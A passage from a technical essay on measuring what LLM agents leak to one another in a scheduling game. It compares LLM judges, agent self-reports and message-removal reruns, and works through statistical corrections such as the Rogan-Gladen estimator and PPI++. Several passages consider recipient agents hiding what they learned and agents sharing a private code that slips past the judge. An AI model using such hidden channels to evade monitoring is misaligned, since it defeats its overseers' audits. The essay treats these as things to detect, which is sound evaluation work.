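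A judge that shares the agents' errors will also confirm them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models that are less accurate than themselves because a judge marks a wrong answer correct when it would have given the same answer.

#### Models that allow for dependence

Newer statistical models don't have to assume independence. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) simulated tests whose errors depended on each other in several ways, and evaluated models that include terms for pairs of tests that err together. These terms add unknowns, so the models require more tests or more assumptions. Two methods run on one set of messages don't supply enough information to estimate them.

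According to *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, assuming independence, even wrongly, can give much better results than treating an imperfect test as the gold standard. An auditor does the latter by scoring self-reports against the judge as if the judge were always right.

Unlike medical tests for one disease, the judge and the self-report measure different things. A model with one hidden truth behind both may therefore estimate something that neither was meant to measure, such as which slots the agents discussed.

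Disagreement between the judge and the self-report is more informative than agreement. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) works out every set of accuracies that is logically consistent with the judges' answers, including sets with correlated errors. In CalBench, the judge and the self-report gave opposite answers for about 36% of the cells that both had marked. A slot is either occupied or free, so if it didn't change during the game, one of them was wrong, though the disagreement doesn't show which.

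### Evidence that could settle it

An auditor could test both the judge and the self-report against a known answer by planting a secret. The auditor would put an errand in a randomly chosen slot and script the sender's message to state the slot, hint at it or not mention it. With 100 messages of each kind, the auditor could calculate separate hit rates for statements and hints, plus a false-alarm rate. Because the slot is random, neither method can do better than chance without information from the message. Scripted messages are probably neater than real ones, so both methods may do better in this test than in practice.

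Guerra and colleagues checked their judges this way, using answers they already knew to be right or wrong. The judges rated the right answers highly only 73.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% when they could also see the benchmark's answer. The statistical model that combined the ratings had passed its usual diagnostic tests, so they could detect the problem only by using the known answers.

Recipients' later choices can show whether a self-report left something out, but how often their moves match their beliefs is a poor measure of this. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, gave Werewolf players running estimates of one another's roles, which a separate program calculated. The players' actions matched the estimates only about 21% of the time, yet the good side won 39.0% of 200 games with the estimates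 and 20.5% of the paired games without them. Surprisingly, the good side gained more when only the werewolves had the estimates than when only the good side had them. Gao and colleagues leave the cause open. A low match rate therefore doesn't rule out that the information had an effect, nor does a better result show that agents used it as intended.

Runs with the message removed or replaced avoid this problem because they compare the same agent with and without the information. They are expensive, so it makes sense to use them where the judge and the self-report disagree, for example where the judge marks slot 4 and agent 0 reports no change. If these runs show that the message makes agent 0 avoid slot 4, agent 0 used information that it didn't report.

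The best reference for what a reader could infer is a sample labeled by at least two people. The auditor should sample all four groups of cells, including the 14,457 or so that neither method marked, because labeling only the disagreements would miss every error the two methods share. If the labelers checked 50 of those unmarked cells and found that the messages did reveal something in five of them, the estimate for the whole group would be about 1,450 leaks that both methods missed.

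### Correcting for the judge's errors

A labeled sample also makes it possible to correct the judge's overall leak rate. Epidemiologists use this formula, known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

The observed rate is the share of messages that the judge flags. Sensitivity is the share of leaking messages that it flags, and specificity is the share of non-leaking messages that it clears, both estimated from the labeled sample. If the judge flags 30% of messages, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the true rate is

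$$\frac{0.30 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.25}{0.75} \approx 33.3\%.$$

For example, if 300 of 900 messages leak, the judge flags 240 of them. It also flags 30 of the other 600, for a total of 270 flags, or 30% of the messages. The correction gives a leak rate for the whole set but doesn't identify the 60 leaks that the judge missed.

#### When the correction fails

The denominator is Youden's J. When J is zero, the judge flags leaking and non-leaking messages equally often, and its answers contain no information about the true rate, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes. When J is small, the formula magnifies every error. The 27-billion-parameter judge that did poorly on inferable facts had a J of only 0.08, so a one-percentage-point error in its observed rate would become a 12.5-point error in the corrected rate.

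The formula can also give an impossible result. If the example judge flagged 3% of messages, the estimated leak rate would be −2.7%, because the judge's false-alarm rate means it should flag 5% of messages even if none contained leaks. When leaks are rare, a small error in the estimated specificity can affect the result more than anything else.

The most serious failure arises in comparisons between agents. Suppose a second agent also leaks in 33.3% of its messages, but more often through hints, so the judge's sensitivity for it is only 0.50. The judge flags 20% of its messages. Correcting that figure with the first agent's error rates gives (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.75, which is still 20%. The true gap between the agents is zero, but the correction widens the measured gap from 10 points to 13.3.

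Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a failure in real data. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.094 for one model's answers and 0.382 for another's. When the correction used the same error rates for every model, the comparison could favor the wrong model with high confidence. In Li's study, reusing the old version's error rates raised the comparison's average error from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points, though noise in those rates probably explains some of the increase. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference in J between models, with confidence intervals.

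#### Confidence intervals

A corrected rate is uncertain because the auditor has judged only some of the messages and labeled even fewer. Rogan and Gladen's own confidence interval performs poorly, and several alternatives treat sensitivity and specificity as known, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a later interval that includes both kinds of uncertainty. With $\theta$ for the corrected rate, $p$ for the observed rate among $n$ judged messages, $q_1$ for the sensitivity estimated from $m_1$ labeled leaks, and $q_0$ for the specificity estimated from $m_0$ labeled non-leaks, the variance is approximately

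$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}.$$

With 1,000 judged messages, 100 labeled leaks and 100 labeled non-leaks, the example's estimate of 33.3% has a 95% interval from about 27% to 40%. Lee and colleagues' small-sample adjustments change this only slightly. An interval calculated without accounting for the judge's errors would run from 27.2% to 32.8% and exclude the true rate.

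However, 200 human labels on randomly chosen messages would give an interval of nearly the same width without a judge. Even with unlimited judged messages, the corrected interval would narrow only to about 28% to 38%. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, was accurate enough to improve on the same number of human labels used directly. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. For comparisons between two agent versions, Li found that adding a judge to 80 labeled tasks made the interval only 5% narrower.

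Another method, PPI++ (a form of prediction-powered inference), starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{human rate in sample} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's overall rate} - \text{judge's rate in sample}).$$

If people find leaks in 33% of a labeled sample, and the judge flags 28% of that sample and 30% of all messages, then with $\lambda = 0.5$ the estimate is 33% plus half the 2-point difference, or 34%. PPI++ chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor judge gets little weight. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ performed much better than the Rogan-Gladen correction when J was low.

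The weakness of PPI++ is that the labeled sample must be representative of the messages under audit. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction stays valid even if the leak rate differs between the labeled sample and the audited messages, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't change. PPI++ is therefore the better choice for an auditor who can label a random sample of each agent's messages. Rogan-Gladen is useful when the labels come from an older or deliberately unbalanced sample and there is good reason to think the judge's error rates still apply.

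*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a third approach, combining a small labeled set with a large judged one and limiting how bad the judge's error rates can be. This should help prevent absurd estimates if the limits are right.

### Which method to use

A judge is a better starting point than a self-report when the recipient may be hiding what it learned. But if the sender and recipient share a private code, the judge may not detect what their messages reveal. The auditor can still plant a fact, change it between otherwise identical runs, and test whether the recipient's choices change with it.

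| Question | Method to use first | Condition for trusting it | Check to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could a stranger infer from the messages? | External judge that sees only the messages | It does well on both stated and hinted facts | Human labels on a random sample |
| What did this recipient come to believe? | Self-reports from before and after the messages | They beat uninformed reports and help to predict later choices | A different model that reads the same thread |
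| Did the recipient use the message? | Reruns with the message removed or replaced | There are enough runs, and the recipient has a reason to act on the fact | Self-reports from the same runs |
| Which of two agents leaks more? | External judge, corrected separately for each agent | J is high enough for both agents | Self-reports from the same recipients |
| What leaked to a recipient that may hide what it learned? | External judge with the context the recipient had | The agents don't share a private code | Planted secrets and later choices |
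| Are the agents using a private code? | Reruns that change a planted secret | The message is the only route from the secret to the recipient | Reruns with the message replaced |
| What do typed messages reveal? | Fixed rules for each message type | The rules cover what the messages imply as well as what they state | A judge that answers the same question as the rules |
| How much leaks when nobody has a record of the private facts? | External judge, corrected with human labels | At least two labelers agree well, and the sample represents the messages | Planted secrets in test accounts |
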